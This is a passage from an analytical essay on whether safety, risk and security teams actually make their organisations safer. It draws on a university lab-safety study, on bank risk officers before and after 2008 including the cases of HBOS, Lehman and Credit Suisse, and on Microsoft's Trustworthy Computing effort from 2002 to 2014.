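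Watching people has an advantage over interviewing them, because someone who spends a week on an audit may sincerely describe it as preventing accidents. But neither method shows whether the work reduced injuries, which a record or procedure might do indirectly, months later and somewhere else. Twelve people are also a small sample, although a survey of 5,495 safety professionals in 12 countries, which Provan, Woods and colleagues cite, suggests that their tasks were typical. Most respondents in every country checked compliance, wrote procedures and investigated accidents. Provan, Woods and colleagues also find no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve safety in their organisations. That is a serious gap in the evidence after decades of employing them, but it does not show that they make no difference.

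### When the overhead complaint is right

The best evidence for engineers who call safety teams overhead is safety clutter, a term Rae and colleagues coined in 2018 for procedures, documents, roles and activities that exist in the name of safety but do not make the actual work safer. A position paper from RMIT, an Australian university, cites Sidney Dekker's argument that in many settings safety has not improved in step with the growth of procedures. Lingard's *What is safety clutter, really?* notes a growing view that some safety practices reduce a company's ability to protect people, presumably because they take attention away from serious hazards.

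The Safety of Work's episode on clutter describes several ways it arises. Two activities may do the same job, in which case at least one is unnecessary. A company may also take a precaution that suits one task and require it for every task, or write a rule in more detail than the work needs. The time soon adds up. If 200 workers each spend five minutes a day on a form, they spend about 3,800 hours on it over 230 working days, or roughly two full-time jobs.

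Companies rarely ask whether a new form is worth adding. myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* quotes the finding that none of the organisations in one study demanded evidence before adding a safety activity, which made adding easier than removing. Anyone who wants to abolish a form has to prove that work will be just as safe without it, which is almost impossible. The Challenger commission's rule that those who say a thing is safe must prove it makes sense for a shuttle launch, but a company that applies it to every form will almost never remove one.

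Forms also differ from launches in that people fill them in thousands of times, so a company could drop a form at half its sites, keep it at the rest and compare the hazards that each half found. Rae and colleagues propose judging an activity by what it contributes to safety, how confident people are in that contribution, and whether they agree about it. WorkSafe Queensland's talk *Safety clutter and what to do about it* urges safety staff to go and see how people actually use their procedures.

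Agreement among workers that a check is clutter is not enough to show that it is, though. If a check catches a deadly fault once in every 1,000 uses, a worker who has done it 200 times has an 82% chance of never having seen it catch anything (0.999²⁰⁰), and may honestly call it clutter. Someone who sees the results from every site has to judge whether it is.

### Two groups in the same laboratories

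A safety team with real responsibilities can still choose how to carry them out. *To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) compares two groups of safety officers at a large American research university, which Huising calls Eastern. One group oversaw radioactive materials, and the other oversaw biological materials such as viruses and toxins. Seventy-one laboratories used both kinds of material, so both groups dealt with the same researchers.

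The groups had equivalent legal duties and similar qualifications. Each ran its own affairs and reported annually to the provost, one of the university's most senior officials. Each also had a kind of stop authority, because a laboratory needed a licence to use either material, and the head of each group chaired the committee that approved applications. But the groups' founders had divided up the work differently in 1949 and 1977, and their successors had kept those arrangements.

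| | Radiation officers | Biosafety officers |
|---|---|---|
| Advice, training and licences | Did it themselves | Did it themselves |
| Waste, supplies and spills | Did it themselves | Left it to contractors, other departments and the laboratories |
| Visits to a laboratory | Two or three a month | Yearly inspection and training |
| Complaints settled in the laboratory | 7 of 7 | 2 of 13 |

For decades the difference did not visibly harm either group. In 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency inspected the university, mainly over its handling of chemicals, and Eastern agreed to set up a formal system for managing compliance. It hired new managers, and each department hired a coordinator, so researchers who were annoyed with a safety officer now had someone to complain to. Huising observed these changes on site five days a week for four months, then returned for several days a month over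 22 months.

Both groups required researchers to keep laboratory doors closed, and researchers hated it. One said her research group would have to shut doors about 40 times a day, and opening them with chemicals in hand made a spill more likely. When a radiation officer found a door open, he listened to everyone's complaints and sympathised, but still insisted on the rule. Over the next two days he came back, put his head round the door and waved. The researchers could see that the rule was a nuisance to him too, since he had to get his carts through the same doors.

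The biosafety officers reprimanded laboratories for open doors at the yearly inspection. They did not know how much the closed-door rule annoyed people, who complained to the coordinators instead. The coordinators asked which regulation required the rule. None did, because the officers had made it on their own professional judgment. The officers had to justify the rule, and only a law would have been enough. The coordinators recommended abolishing it, and the university replaced every sign that told researchers to keep the door closed.

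Discarded needles caused a similar dispute. A radiation officer once found a contaminated needle in the wrong container. When the researcher blamed confusing training, the officer listened, told her to fix the mistake, left the right containers and had the whole laboratory retrained within a week. Managers never heard about the incident. The biosafety officers, however, issued formal warnings about needle disposal under rules that researchers found confusing. After the researchers complained, managers transferred the work to the radiation officers, who got extra staff and money for taking it on.

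The radiation officers also did favours outside their job. They lent a professor their own laboratory during building work and moved his equipment into it. He later gave them information about the faculty that they found invaluable. The most senior officer climbed into a vent room to change filthy filters because a contractor would have taken days to come. At a meeting about moving several laboratories, the staff responsible for chemical and biological materials talked for 70 minutes and left the departments to hire outside technicians. A radiation officer then spoke for under five minutes and promised that his group would move the radioactive material if researchers stopped using it two days beforehand.

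Favours earned goodwill, but the visits also taught the officers where the dangers were. One officer with 40 years' experience went more often to laboratories where people were tense because they were close to a discovery or about to publish, since they made mistakes. The biosafety officers read the scientific journals but knew less about daily work. One of them gave a student the wrong answer about how to throw away a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material. The contractors who collected biological waste sometimes noticed bins outside laboratories that had never produced any. This led a junior biosafety officer to several laboratories working with pathogens that his group had not known about. A senior colleague thought such detective work was unnecessary because laboratories were supposed to register.

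Collecting the waste is a much cheaper way to learn what people are doing than hiring the large technical staffs that the Columbia board admired, but the officers lose some prestige by doing it. Researchers called the radiation officers a "nuisance" and worse, and probably didn't realize that the man checking the pipes under a bench had a doctorate.

The difference in complaints was too large to be luck. Nine of the 20 complaints ended in the laboratory, including all seven about the radiation officers. If chance alone had decided which nine ended there, all seven would have been among them about once in 2,000 tries. But the study compared only two groups, which may have differed in other ways. For example, founders who chose to keep the chores may also have hired more sociable people. Huising also saw how individual disputes ended, which makes her explanation more believable than the numbers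 alone would.

Huising also notes limits to the finding. The researchers at Eastern outranked the safety officers, and their complaints mattered only once managers began to collect them. In professions where trained assistants already do the routine work, the experts cannot easily take it back. A software company resembles Eastern in that its engineers often have higher standing than the people who review their work.

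### The price of settling things quietly

The study measured complaints and control over work, but did not compare how many people each group kept from harm. Before the new system, the groups' different ways of working had not produced a difference in recorded accidents. The radiation officers were clearly better at getting researchers to cooperate, but that is only part of a safety team's job.

Their methods also left little evidence. One officer told Huising that when you fix a problem in the laboratory yourself, nobody complains and "there is no record". That spares the researcher embarrassment and makes the next visit easier. But if every officer deals with misplaced needles this way, nobody can see that needles are going into the wrong containers all over the university. Trends can be missed even when records exist, as happened when NASA's Marshall centre had the figures on O-ring damage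 but didn't notice the trend.

A popular team can also protect a bad rule. One fair complaint about the radiation officers was that they required the door to be shut even when the radioactive material was locked in a fridge. There may have been a good reason, but no manager ever asked for it, because the officers had persuaded the researchers to accept the rule. The biosafety officers' version of the rule did receive scrutiny that might have shown it to be unnecessary, but only because those officers were bad at dealing with people. Radiation officers could keep their goodwill and still guard against both problems by logging each needle and each complaint without naming the laboratory.

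## Risk managers in banks before and after 2008

Banks offer better statistics on their safety staff than universities or space agencies do. A listed bank has a daily share price and regularly reports how many of its loans have gone bad, and American banks must also disclose what their five highest-paid executives earn. Researchers can therefore compare dozens of banks that gave their risk staff different standing before the same financial crisis in 2007 and 2008.

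### Risk officers and the three lines of defence

A bank makes money by taking risks, so its risk staff try to prevent losses large enough to cripple the bank rather than eliminate risk altogether. The chief risk officer oversees this work across all of the bank's businesses. American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* (2007) noted that the post had been rare a decade earlier, and that it was gaining prominence just as the industry seemed to have suffered a widespread failure of risk management.

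Many banks divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The first line is the traders and lenders who take the risks and are responsible for them. The second line oversees them and consists of separate functions such as compliance, credit risk and market risk, as finews.asia's *Credit Suisse May Have Learned the Wrong Lesson* explains. Internal audit is the third line and checks the other two. A 2026 White House accord calls for similar layers at AI companies.

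In a bank, the authority to stop a deal is usually exercised through a limit, such as a cap on how much the bank may lend to one client. Traders have to persuade someone to allow a trade only if it would exceed the limit. This puts the burden of proof in advance on whoever wants to exceed the limit, but only if they cannot raise it themselves.

Risk staff disagree about what they should offer their colleagues. Mikes, a Harvard researcher, found that some risk teams focused on measuring risk. Others were sceptical of the numbers and instead gave senior managers scenarios and expert opinions about emerging dangers.

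### Warnings at HBOS, limits at Lehman

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, from 2002. He oversaw executives' compliance with the rules of the Financial Services Authority, then the regulator, and reported to the bank's finance chief, according to *Crosby resigns from FSA following HBOS allegations*. Moore later told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the board that the bank was going too fast and should slow down. In written evidence quoted in StrategicRisk's *A senior risk officer warned that the bank was moving too fast*, he compared his job to being "a man in a rowing boat trying to slow down an oil tanker".

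Moore maintains that the chief executive, James Crosby, personally fired him in November 2004, after he presented research to the board and its audit committee. Crosby said the post had become redundant. Moore told The Herald that this was impossible because the regulator required the bank to have someone in the role. He also told a later inquiry that executives had threatened and sworn at colleagues who investigated risks, according to News Sniffer's *HBOS executives 'threatened' colleagues who questioned risk-taking*. In October 2008 the government had to put billions of pounds into HBOS, and Lloyds TSB then took it over.

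Much of this story rests on Moore's own word, and the bank's collapse does not prove that his particular reasons were right. Although he could speak to the board, which many safety staff cannot, by his account the chief executive could still remove him. The five American ethics bodies that wanted only the board to be able to dismiss a compliance officer were trying to fix this weakness.

Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank whose failure in September 2008 turned a credit squeeze into a panic, employed roughly 450 professionals in its risk group. Every day the firm compared its exposure with a firm-wide limit, based on how much it could lose and still make a minimal profit. Lehman assured the Securities and Exchange Commission in writing that this limit was a "binding constraint". But in 2006 and 2007 the risk function reported to the head of a business line instead of directly to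 senior management, according to a hearing document from the House Financial Services Committee (2010).

Lehman's bankruptcy court appointed an examiner, Anton Valukas, to investigate the bank's collapse. His nine-volume *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (2010) begins with risk. A Los Angeles Times column on his findings, *Lehman's collapse was all its own fault*, describes how little the bank's risk controls restrained anyone. When Lehman's risky holdings exceeded its limits, it raised the limits. It also ran regular stress tests, which estimate losses in a range of bad scenarios, but left out its riskiest property and private-equity investments.

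Lehman kept its risk officers but sidelined them. They could measure the firm's exposure and compare it with the limit, but Lehman overrode the limit whenever it would have stopped the firm from doing something. The shuttle programme had a similar power because it granted its own waivers.

### What Ellul and Yerramilli measured

Both stories concern banks that failed, and failures alone cannot show whether stronger risk staff would have helped. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2012, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013), Ellul and Yerramilli tested this on both banks that did well and banks that did badly. They started with the 100 largest American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks, and kept the 72 with publicly traded shares. These 72 held 78% of the American banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

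For each company and each year from 1994 to 2009, they searched annual reports and other filings by hand and recorded six things:

- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the person's pay, leaving out shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay
- whether any independent director on the board committee that oversaw risk had worked in banking or finance
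- whether that committee met more often than the average.

They combined the six into an index using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between banks as possible. In 2005 and 2006, just before the crisis, Wells Fargo scored highest at 1.27 and Corus Bankshares, a much smaller company, scored lowest at 0.14.

The index measures a risk officer's standing by rank, pay and the board's attention. These are reasonable signs that colleagues take someone seriously, but the index does not record which deals the officer could stop or what happened after an objection.

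Their main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. It averaged 4.7% over the whole period. They then asked whether banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 did better in 2007 and 2008, allowing for size, profitability, capital, and several other features.

An index one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6% lower tail risk. One standard deviation is about 0.28, slightly less than the gap between Citigroup (0.48) and Bank of America (0.79). By the study's figures, the average fall on the worst days would have been roughly 7% instead of nearly 8%, a modest difference.

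The link with bad loans was larger in practical terms. The coefficient was −0.019 with a standard error of 0.008, so where the index was 0.28 higher, bad loans as a share of the bank's assets were about half a percentage point lower. Bad loans averaged only 0.8% of assets over the whole period. But the estimate is imprecise, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Banks with a higher index also made more profit and had better share returns in those two years.

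The link between strong risk staff and smaller holdings of the mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis shrank and was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the very largest banks holding disproportionately more of them. Avoiding these securities would be an obvious way for risk staff to have helped their banks, but the study is better evidence that the banks fared differently than of how their risk staff made the difference.

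A high score was no guarantee either. Wachovia scored an above-average 0.83 and still had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008.

Banks with a higher index had higher share returns only during the crisis. In other years there was no link, so a risk officer asking for staff in 2005 could not have used share returns to show that a strong risk function benefited shareholders.

### Reporting to the board

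The index does not cover whether the chief risk officer reports to the chief executive or to the board. In *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined this reporting line in up to 372 American banks. Banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008. Having a risk committee made no difference to returns.

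Ellul and Yerramilli's results also suggest that the board matters. When they separated the risk officer's relative pay from the quality of the board's risk committee, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans in the crisis were linked mainly to having a committee with financial experience that met often. The officer's pay was linked mainly to profits. A reporting line to the board is probably less useful to a risk officer if the directors don't understand a warning or don't meet often enough to act on it.

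However, neither result shows that moving a reporting line would change a bank's behaviour. Directors who ask to hear from the risk officer in person probably worry about risk anyway. Aebi and colleagues measured performance by shareholder returns, an imperfect measure of safety because a government rescue can spare shareholders part of a loss.

### Cautious banks or effective risk staff?

Cautious banks may both empower their risk staff and take fewer risks, in which case the staff might deserve none of the credit for the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this in their data. Banks whose share prices fell especially far in 1998, when a financial crisis in Russia shook the markets, had weaker risk functions over the next decade than others of similar size. They did not strengthen those functions any faster either, so the losses apparently did little to change aggressive banks.

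The researchers compared each bank with itself in different years between 1995 and 2010. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the following year was 13.2% lower. A simpler comparison between banks found a difference of 5.4%. A permanently cautious culture cannot explain the 13.2% difference, because it would have been present in every year.

A change in a bank's appetite for risk could still explain the result, because a board that has just become nervous may promote its risk officer and sell risky assets at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore needed something that would strengthen a bank's risk function without reflecting its own appetite for risk. They used the average increase in the index between 1998 and 2000 at *other* banks of similar size. If a bank followed its peers, part of its later score would have come from their example rather than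 its own appetite for risk.

This method gave a larger but much less certain estimate of the link with tail risk in the crisis. The coefficient was −0.049 with a standard error of 0.027, so the data are compatible with a large reduction and, just about, with none. The method also assumes that what similar banks did around 1999 affected a bank's later risk only through that bank's own risk function. This is questionable because a law passed that year let banks enter new businesses, and banks of the same size may have entered the same ones. Another test allowed past losses to influence the index and produced an effect about ten times as large as the basic estimate, which is so large that it gives the basic estimate little support.

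Ellul and Yerramilli wrote that both explanations probably matter and are very hard to tell apart. Comparing each bank with itself provides convincing evidence that fixed culture does not explain everything. The evidence against a change of mood is weaker, and 10.6% is not a reliable estimate of the benefit a bank would get from promoting its risk officer.

Studies using other measures have similar findings and the same difficulty. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a study of mortgage lenders which found that loans defaulted less often where the risk manager's pay made up a larger share of the total paid to top executives. Baugh, Ege and Yust found in *Internal control quality and bank risk-taking and performance* that banks that admitted serious weaknesses in their internal controls between 2005 and 2017 later took more risk and performed worse.

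### When the law created the posts

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, came closer to an experiment because it required some banks to create risk oversight arrangements that others already had. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets had to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer who reported to both the chief executive and that committee.

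Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 and compared the two groups. Risk fell after the law passed, but the new committees had no detectable effect of their own. The researchers found weak evidence that appointing a chief risk officer raised risk.

The researchers also compared banks just above each size threshold with banks just below it, since the two groups should otherwise be alike. In 2019 they reported no effect from committees or risk officers. But in a 2023 summary, Balasubramanyan and colleagues said that too few banks were near $50 billion to run this test for chief risk officers. The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, still found no evidence that either arrangement changed a bank's risk.

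These findings conflict less with Ellul and Yerramilli's than they appear to, because the two studies counted different things. Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief credit or compliance officer as a chief risk officer if the job covered the whole company, and by that definition 96% of their banks already had one in 2006. The differences between banks just before the crisis therefore came mostly from the officer's rank and pay and from the board committee. The later study tested whether having the post at all made a difference.

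In banks that appointed a risk officer only because Dodd-Frank required it, the new officer probably had little influence. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that some of these banks may have complied while regarding the requirement as a nuisance, which would be a case of decoupling. Their result suggests that legally requiring a safety post may not be enough to make a company safer.

Chief risk officers may also have made some banks less careful. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examines why banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives soared after many of them appointed chief risk officers. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of a loan. The paper argues that risk experts aimed to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", meaning profit relative to the risk taken. This goal favours any product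 whose danger the bank's models understate.

In an account from the University of Toronto, Pernell said that risk managers had stopped stressing their ability to reduce risk and "played up their ability to maximize profits". A safety team accused of being overhead can respond the same way and may win a seat among senior executives, but it then gives up the reason for having the team. Pernell adds that the risk managers' appointments probably led other managers to relax, because they could assume someone else was already handling risk.

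### Complete structures that still failed

The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which both Houses of Parliament had appointed to examine British banking, criticised the three lines of defence model itself in *Changing banking for good* (2013). The commission thought the model had blurred responsibility and given banks a false sense of security, and that staff in risk, compliance and audit had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money.

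Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for much of 2022. Laura Izurieta gave up the role on 29 April after talks about her departure, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023). Her successor, Kim Olson, took over in December, according to Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023). The vacancy cannot explain the whole failure, because by the time Izurieta stepped down, the bank had already bought most of the bonds that led to its collapse. It may be better evidence of how little the bank's leaders felt they needed a chief risk officer while interest rates were rising.

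Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion in 2021 on one client, Archegos, which managed the fortune of the investor Bill Hwang. Archegos had borrowed from several banks to buy enormous holdings of shares. When prices fell, it could not meet its lenders' demands for more collateral and defaulted. The law firm Paul, Weiss, which Credit Suisse's directors hired to investigate, found no fraud and concluded that the bank had not lacked risk controls or processes.

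Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) lists seven units and committees whose staff were supposed to watch for this kind of danger. Suppose each had an even chance of stopping a reckless position. If they acted independently, all seven would miss it only about 0.8% of the time (0.5⁷). But units in the same bank often rely on the same figures and answer to the same executives, and each may assume that another is handling the problem. In the worst case, all seven together would be no more likely to stop the position than one alone.

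Paul, Weiss (2021) called the Archegos risks "conspicuous" and found that both the business and the risk function had failed to heed the signs. The firm also found that some individuals had raised concerns properly, but they could not make anyone act.

The report also described a "significant reduction in risk officer experience bank-wide", and the chief executive, Thomas Gottstein, told Fortune (2021) that the bank had lost experienced people from both its first and second lines of defence. A junior risk officer may hold the same formal powers as an experienced predecessor, but will find it harder to stand up to a trader with a profitable client. BNN Bloomberg reported that the head of risk and compliance, Lara Warner, left afterwards, along with several senior bankers.

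The bank's special committee suggested charging the trading business for the risk that clients might not pay. Traders charged for that risk every day would have had their own reason to limit it, before any risk officer objected. finews.asia could not find the proposal in management's published response. Management instead created another post, a chief business risk officer for the investment bank.

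## Security teams at Microsoft, 2002 to 2026

When a software company ignores its security staff, attackers mostly break into its customers' computers. Its engineers therefore have less reason to listen than employees of a bank, which may lose its own money if it ignores its risk officers. Microsoft's leaders have twice told the whole company to put security ahead of other work, in 2002 and again in 2024. In between, Microsoft developed a security process that it described in unusual detail, and later broke up the group responsible for it.

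### How security staff think colleagues see them

Ashenden and Sasse (2013), in *CISOs and Organisational Culture*, interviewed five chief information security officers, who are responsible for protecting their organisations' data and systems. The five worked in oil, banking, insurance, media and government. The officers themselves raised both complaints, that security teams are overhead and that they are zealots. One feared that colleagues saw security as "an impediment to doing business" and admitted that "it's too important to us, it's not important to anybody else". Another called his own efforts to educate staff "preaching".

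The officers borrowed the language of business and marketing to get their colleagues to listen. One talked about delivery channels and "the biggest bang for your buck". They could not tell whether this worked, because they mostly sent messages and counted visits to a website. All five sometimes spoke of their colleagues as sensible adults and sometimes more like children, and one lured staff to briefings with pizza and video games.

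One officer blamed the "treacle of middle management", where people had other targets to meet. Ashenden and Sasse suggest that senior managers may also prefer security to remain a specialist subject. Having a security office satisfies regulators and lets managers leave the responsibility with it.

Ashenden and Sasse interviewed only five security chiefs and none of their colleagues, so the study shows only what security chiefs believe others think of them. Later research included people outside security teams. *Cyber security is a dark art* (2022) drew on interviews with 15 security chiefs and six senior leaders, and likened the security chief to a soothsayer. The comparison fits because colleagues can seldom check a security chief's forecasts. *Relationship Status* (2025) covered 14 developers and 13 security experts who used Scrum, a popular way of organising software work that is supposed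 to encourage collaboration. The researchers found that the relationship lacked openness, respect and courage, and that there was no workable way to balance business needs against security.

Some security staff spend much of their time trying to improve this reputation. Haney and Lutters interviewed 28 of these "cybersecurity advocates" for *It's Scary…It's Confusing…It's Dull* (2018). The advocates said they had to earn trust first, then be honest about the risks while giving people something practical to do. In quotations that Haney presented in 2019, one called their own profession a "fear-mongering industry", and another said it had a lot of "mythology", meaning precautions that people take because everyone else does. Like the interviews with ethics officers, these interviews cannot show which methods work.

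### Rules that get in the way

Some of the hostility is the security staff's own fault. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of one multinational company. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. But 53 said security measures had blocked their work, and 43 had used unapproved workarounds.

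One new team member waited about four months for access to the systems he needed, using other people's logins until he got it, when he was about to leave. Colleagues taught another employee to get files past the company's filters by having them renamed as a different type. Thirty-seven people wrote down passwords for accounts they rarely used.

Kirlappos and colleagues call these workarounds "shadow security" when people who care about security devise their own substitute for a rule they cannot follow. The substitutes are often less secure than the people using them believe. One employee copied files to an unencrypted memory stick and deleted them afterwards, although deleted files can often be recovered. The security office may never find out, and may take the lack of complaints as a sign that its rules work.

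The security office often just placated employees who did complain. Eight said the concerns they reported seemed to go unnoticed. One, who had told the company that a contractor's laptop still contained a director's information, said staff could raise reservations but nobody would listen.

The participants had answered a notice in a company newsletter, and the security chief had encouraged them to take part, so they may have cared about security more than most employees. If even they used workarounds because they could not follow the rules, more training would not have solved the problem.

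### Microsoft before the memo

In 2001 Microsoft's security staff had the opposite problem, because product groups could refuse to act. Christopher Budd, who joined the Microsoft Security Response Center that April, described the job in BetaNews' *10 years after Bill Gates' Trustworthy Computing memo* (2012). The centre, which handles reports of holes in the company's products, belonged to the marketing organisation for Windows Server because no other group saw the value of fixing the holes.

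Budd and his colleagues kept a list of the excuses they heard for not fixing security holes. One was "It's just a theoretical issue." Another was that nobody would find the hole because nobody had found it so far. Both left the security staff to prove that someone would attack. Budd sometimes felt closer to the outside researchers who reported the holes than to his own colleagues.

A separate team, the Secure Windows Initiative, worked directly with developers. Michael Howard, a member, recalled in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that this went well but that the team could not do it for the whole company. Developers kept asking the same questions, so he and David LeBlanc answered them in a book, *Writing Secure Code*.

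Attacks then ended the argument over whether security issues were only theoretical. In the summer of 2001, Code Red, a worm (a program that spreads itself from computer to computer), infected more than 300,000 Windows machines in two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. Another worm, Nimda, followed. Howard says some customers began to reconsider using Microsoft's web server.

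That autumn the team building .NET, Microsoft's new platform for internet software, found some worrying bugs. It paused development, trained everyone in security and looked for more. In December, Howard spent two hours explaining security holes to Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, and gave him a copy of the book. Gates emailed the following Monday to say he had read it and loved it.

### The memo and the halt

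On 15 January 2002 Gates wrote to every full-time employee that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo in full. Gates told staff that if they had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, "we need to choose security". His reason was commercial, since customers would not use the new features unless they trusted the software. The Register's writer suspected a publicity exercise, and pointed out that Microsoft had made one of the changes Gates praised, to the Outlook email program, only after years of public humiliation.

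Microsoft followed the memo by stopping work. Without that, the memo might have had no more effect than NASA's safety posters. *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002) reports that the Windows division suspended development of its next server system for a month in February. According to eWeek, more than 70 development teams went through security training, and the server's release was delayed. The halt lasted longer than planned, and Gates told customers in July that more than 8,500 engineers had put their work on hold for two months, at a cost of more than $100 million, according to *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002).

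Budd thought the memo "eliminated the resistance" and gave security staff as much weight as colleagues whose main concern was revenue. He later handled Microsoft's crisis communications on security, so he is not neutral, but he had also known the job before the memo. Others remained critical, including Russ Cooper, who had long followed Microsoft's security. A year after the memo, he told Swoyer that the company still had to do more (Swoyer, 2003, *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress*).

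### A review before every release

A company cannot stop work for two months every time it finds a hole. Microsoft therefore spread the same activities over the whole life of a product and called the result the Security Development Lifecycle. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe how it worked:

1. When a project began, the central security team assigned it an adviser, known as the "security buddy", who stayed with it until release.

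2. During design, the product team did threat modelling. It listed what an attacker might want from each component and how the attacker might get it, then decided on countermeasures.

3. While writing the code, engineers ran tools that search for common errors. They also used fuzzing, which means feeding a program corrupted data to see whether it breaks.

4. As customers tried out a test version, the team held a "security push", a concentrated search that covered old code as well as new.

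5. Two to six months before completion, the central team carried out a Final Security Review.

6. After release, staff studied each hole that outsiders reported and asked which test, tool or training would have caught it.

The review shifted the burden of proof to product teams, who had to fill in a questionnaire. Howard's *How Do They Do It?* gives some of the questions. Engineers had to list what they had fuzzed, for example, and explain why any of their code ran with the highest privileges. Reviewers also re-examined bugs that the product team had decided not to fix, in case some were security holes. NASA had no such check on foam strikes once managers had declared them an accepted risk.

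According to O'Reilly's *The Final Security Review*, a product had to successfully complete the review before Microsoft could ship it. But Lipner and Howard wrote that the review was "not simply a pass/fail exercise", since it also gave top management a picture of how well the software would resist attack. Howard wrote that after the review "a decision is made" to release the software or rework parts of it, but did not say who decided. Executives probably had the last word in a serious dispute.

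Early review found problems months before release, when fixing them caused less delay (a lower D in the inequality epL > D) and there was more time to do it properly (a higher e). The adviser's job was to prevent late surprises altogether. Lipner and Howard thought that many holes in a final test were a sign that earlier stages had failed, and that the team should return to those stages as well as fix the holes.

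Microsoft deliberately kept the central team small. Its advisers helped product teams solve their own problems. The radiation officers at Eastern, by contrast, took on researchers' chores, but both groups saw their colleagues' work often enough to understand it.

People also complained that the process was overhead. Mark Cartwright, a Microsoft security manager, recalled that when the company extended it beyond Windows, other teams often criticised it as too "Windows-centric". Microsoft adapted the requirements to different kinds of product. It had already exempted some software that attackers were unlikely to care about, such as stand-alone games for young children.

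### Fewer security bulletins

Microsoft issued a security bulletin when it fixed a hole in a released product. In 2004 Microsoft compared the numbers before and after it had introduced parts of the new process:

| Product | Periods compared | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows server systems | First 320 days of Windows 2000 Server and of Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 |
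| SQL Server 2000, a database | 15 months before and after a major update | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000, an email server | 21 months before and after a major update | 7 | 1 |

The Windows figures, which count only bulletins rated critical or important, fell by 78%, far too much to be luck. If the two systems had been equally prone to bulletins, and each bulletin had been independent, a split at least this favourable to the newer system would happen less than once in 100,000 tries. The Exchange evidence is much weaker, because eight bulletins would split at least as favourably as 7 to 1 about once in 28 tries by chance.

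Apart from luck, the numbers for the database and the email server might have fallen anyway, because both products were older in the second period and outsiders had already found many of the easy holes. The Windows comparison is fairer because both systems were new, but Microsoft had no formal severity scale when Windows 2000 came out, so it had to rate those bulletins afterwards. On the other hand, if researchers searched harder after the worms of 2001, the figures understate the improvement.

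Lipner and Howard themselves called it "premature" to claim conclusively that the process made Microsoft's software more secure. Elsewhere, Howard said it reduced security defects by 50 to 60%, but he had helped design the process and did not explain how he arrived at the figure.

A rough calculation suggests that the halt was good value. It cost $100 million, and Windows Server 2003 apparently avoided 31 bulletins, which works out to about $3.2 million per bulletin. A worm that infected as many machines as Code Red would do that much damage at $11 a machine. The halt may have been worth less than this suggests, because most holes never lead to such a worm and other changes also helped to reduce the bulletins. But the count covers less than a year of the product's life, so the halt may have prevented more bulletins later. Customers would have borne most of the damage, while Microsoft paid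 for the halt, so an engineer who looked only at Microsoft's own costs could still have called it overhead.

Harm did not fall immediately with the number of bulletins, because a worm can spread through a single vulnerability if enough computer owners have not installed the fix. Budd noted that the Slammer and Blaster worms, which struck in the two years after the memo, did even more damage than those of 2001.

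### Breaking up the group in 2014

In September 2014 Microsoft dissolved Trustworthy Computing as a stand-alone group. The company was cutting 18,000 jobs, including an unspecified number in the group, according to *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* (Lemos, 2014). Infosecurity Magazine's *End of an Icon* reported that one part of the group moved to the legal department and another to the Cloud and Enterprise Division, one of Microsoft's main engineering businesses.

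Scott Charney, who led the group, defended the change in Microsoft's *Looking forward trustworthy computing* (2014). He expected faster decisions and thought his staff could embed themselves more fully among the engineers. They would also keep their company-wide responsibility for the Security Development Lifecycle.

Much of Microsoft's experience supports the idea that security is every engineer's job. David Weston, who joined as a tester paid to attack Windows, had assumed that a company could become secure by hiring enough security engineers. He concluded that there would never be enough, and that good security is "a byproduct of good engineering". The Columbia accident board likewise found that NASA's separate safety engineers were too far from the design work to influence it.

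Some outside experts feared that Microsoft was making security less important. They had reason to worry, because the people who reviewed the cloud division's products now reported to the executive who had to sell them. Making security everyone's job can also leave nobody with the authority to insist on it. Charney's arrangement kept the central process but made it less independent, much as NASA's safety offices depended on the programmes they checked. How much this mattered depended on whether the division's leaders would accept a delay.

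### The review board and the second order

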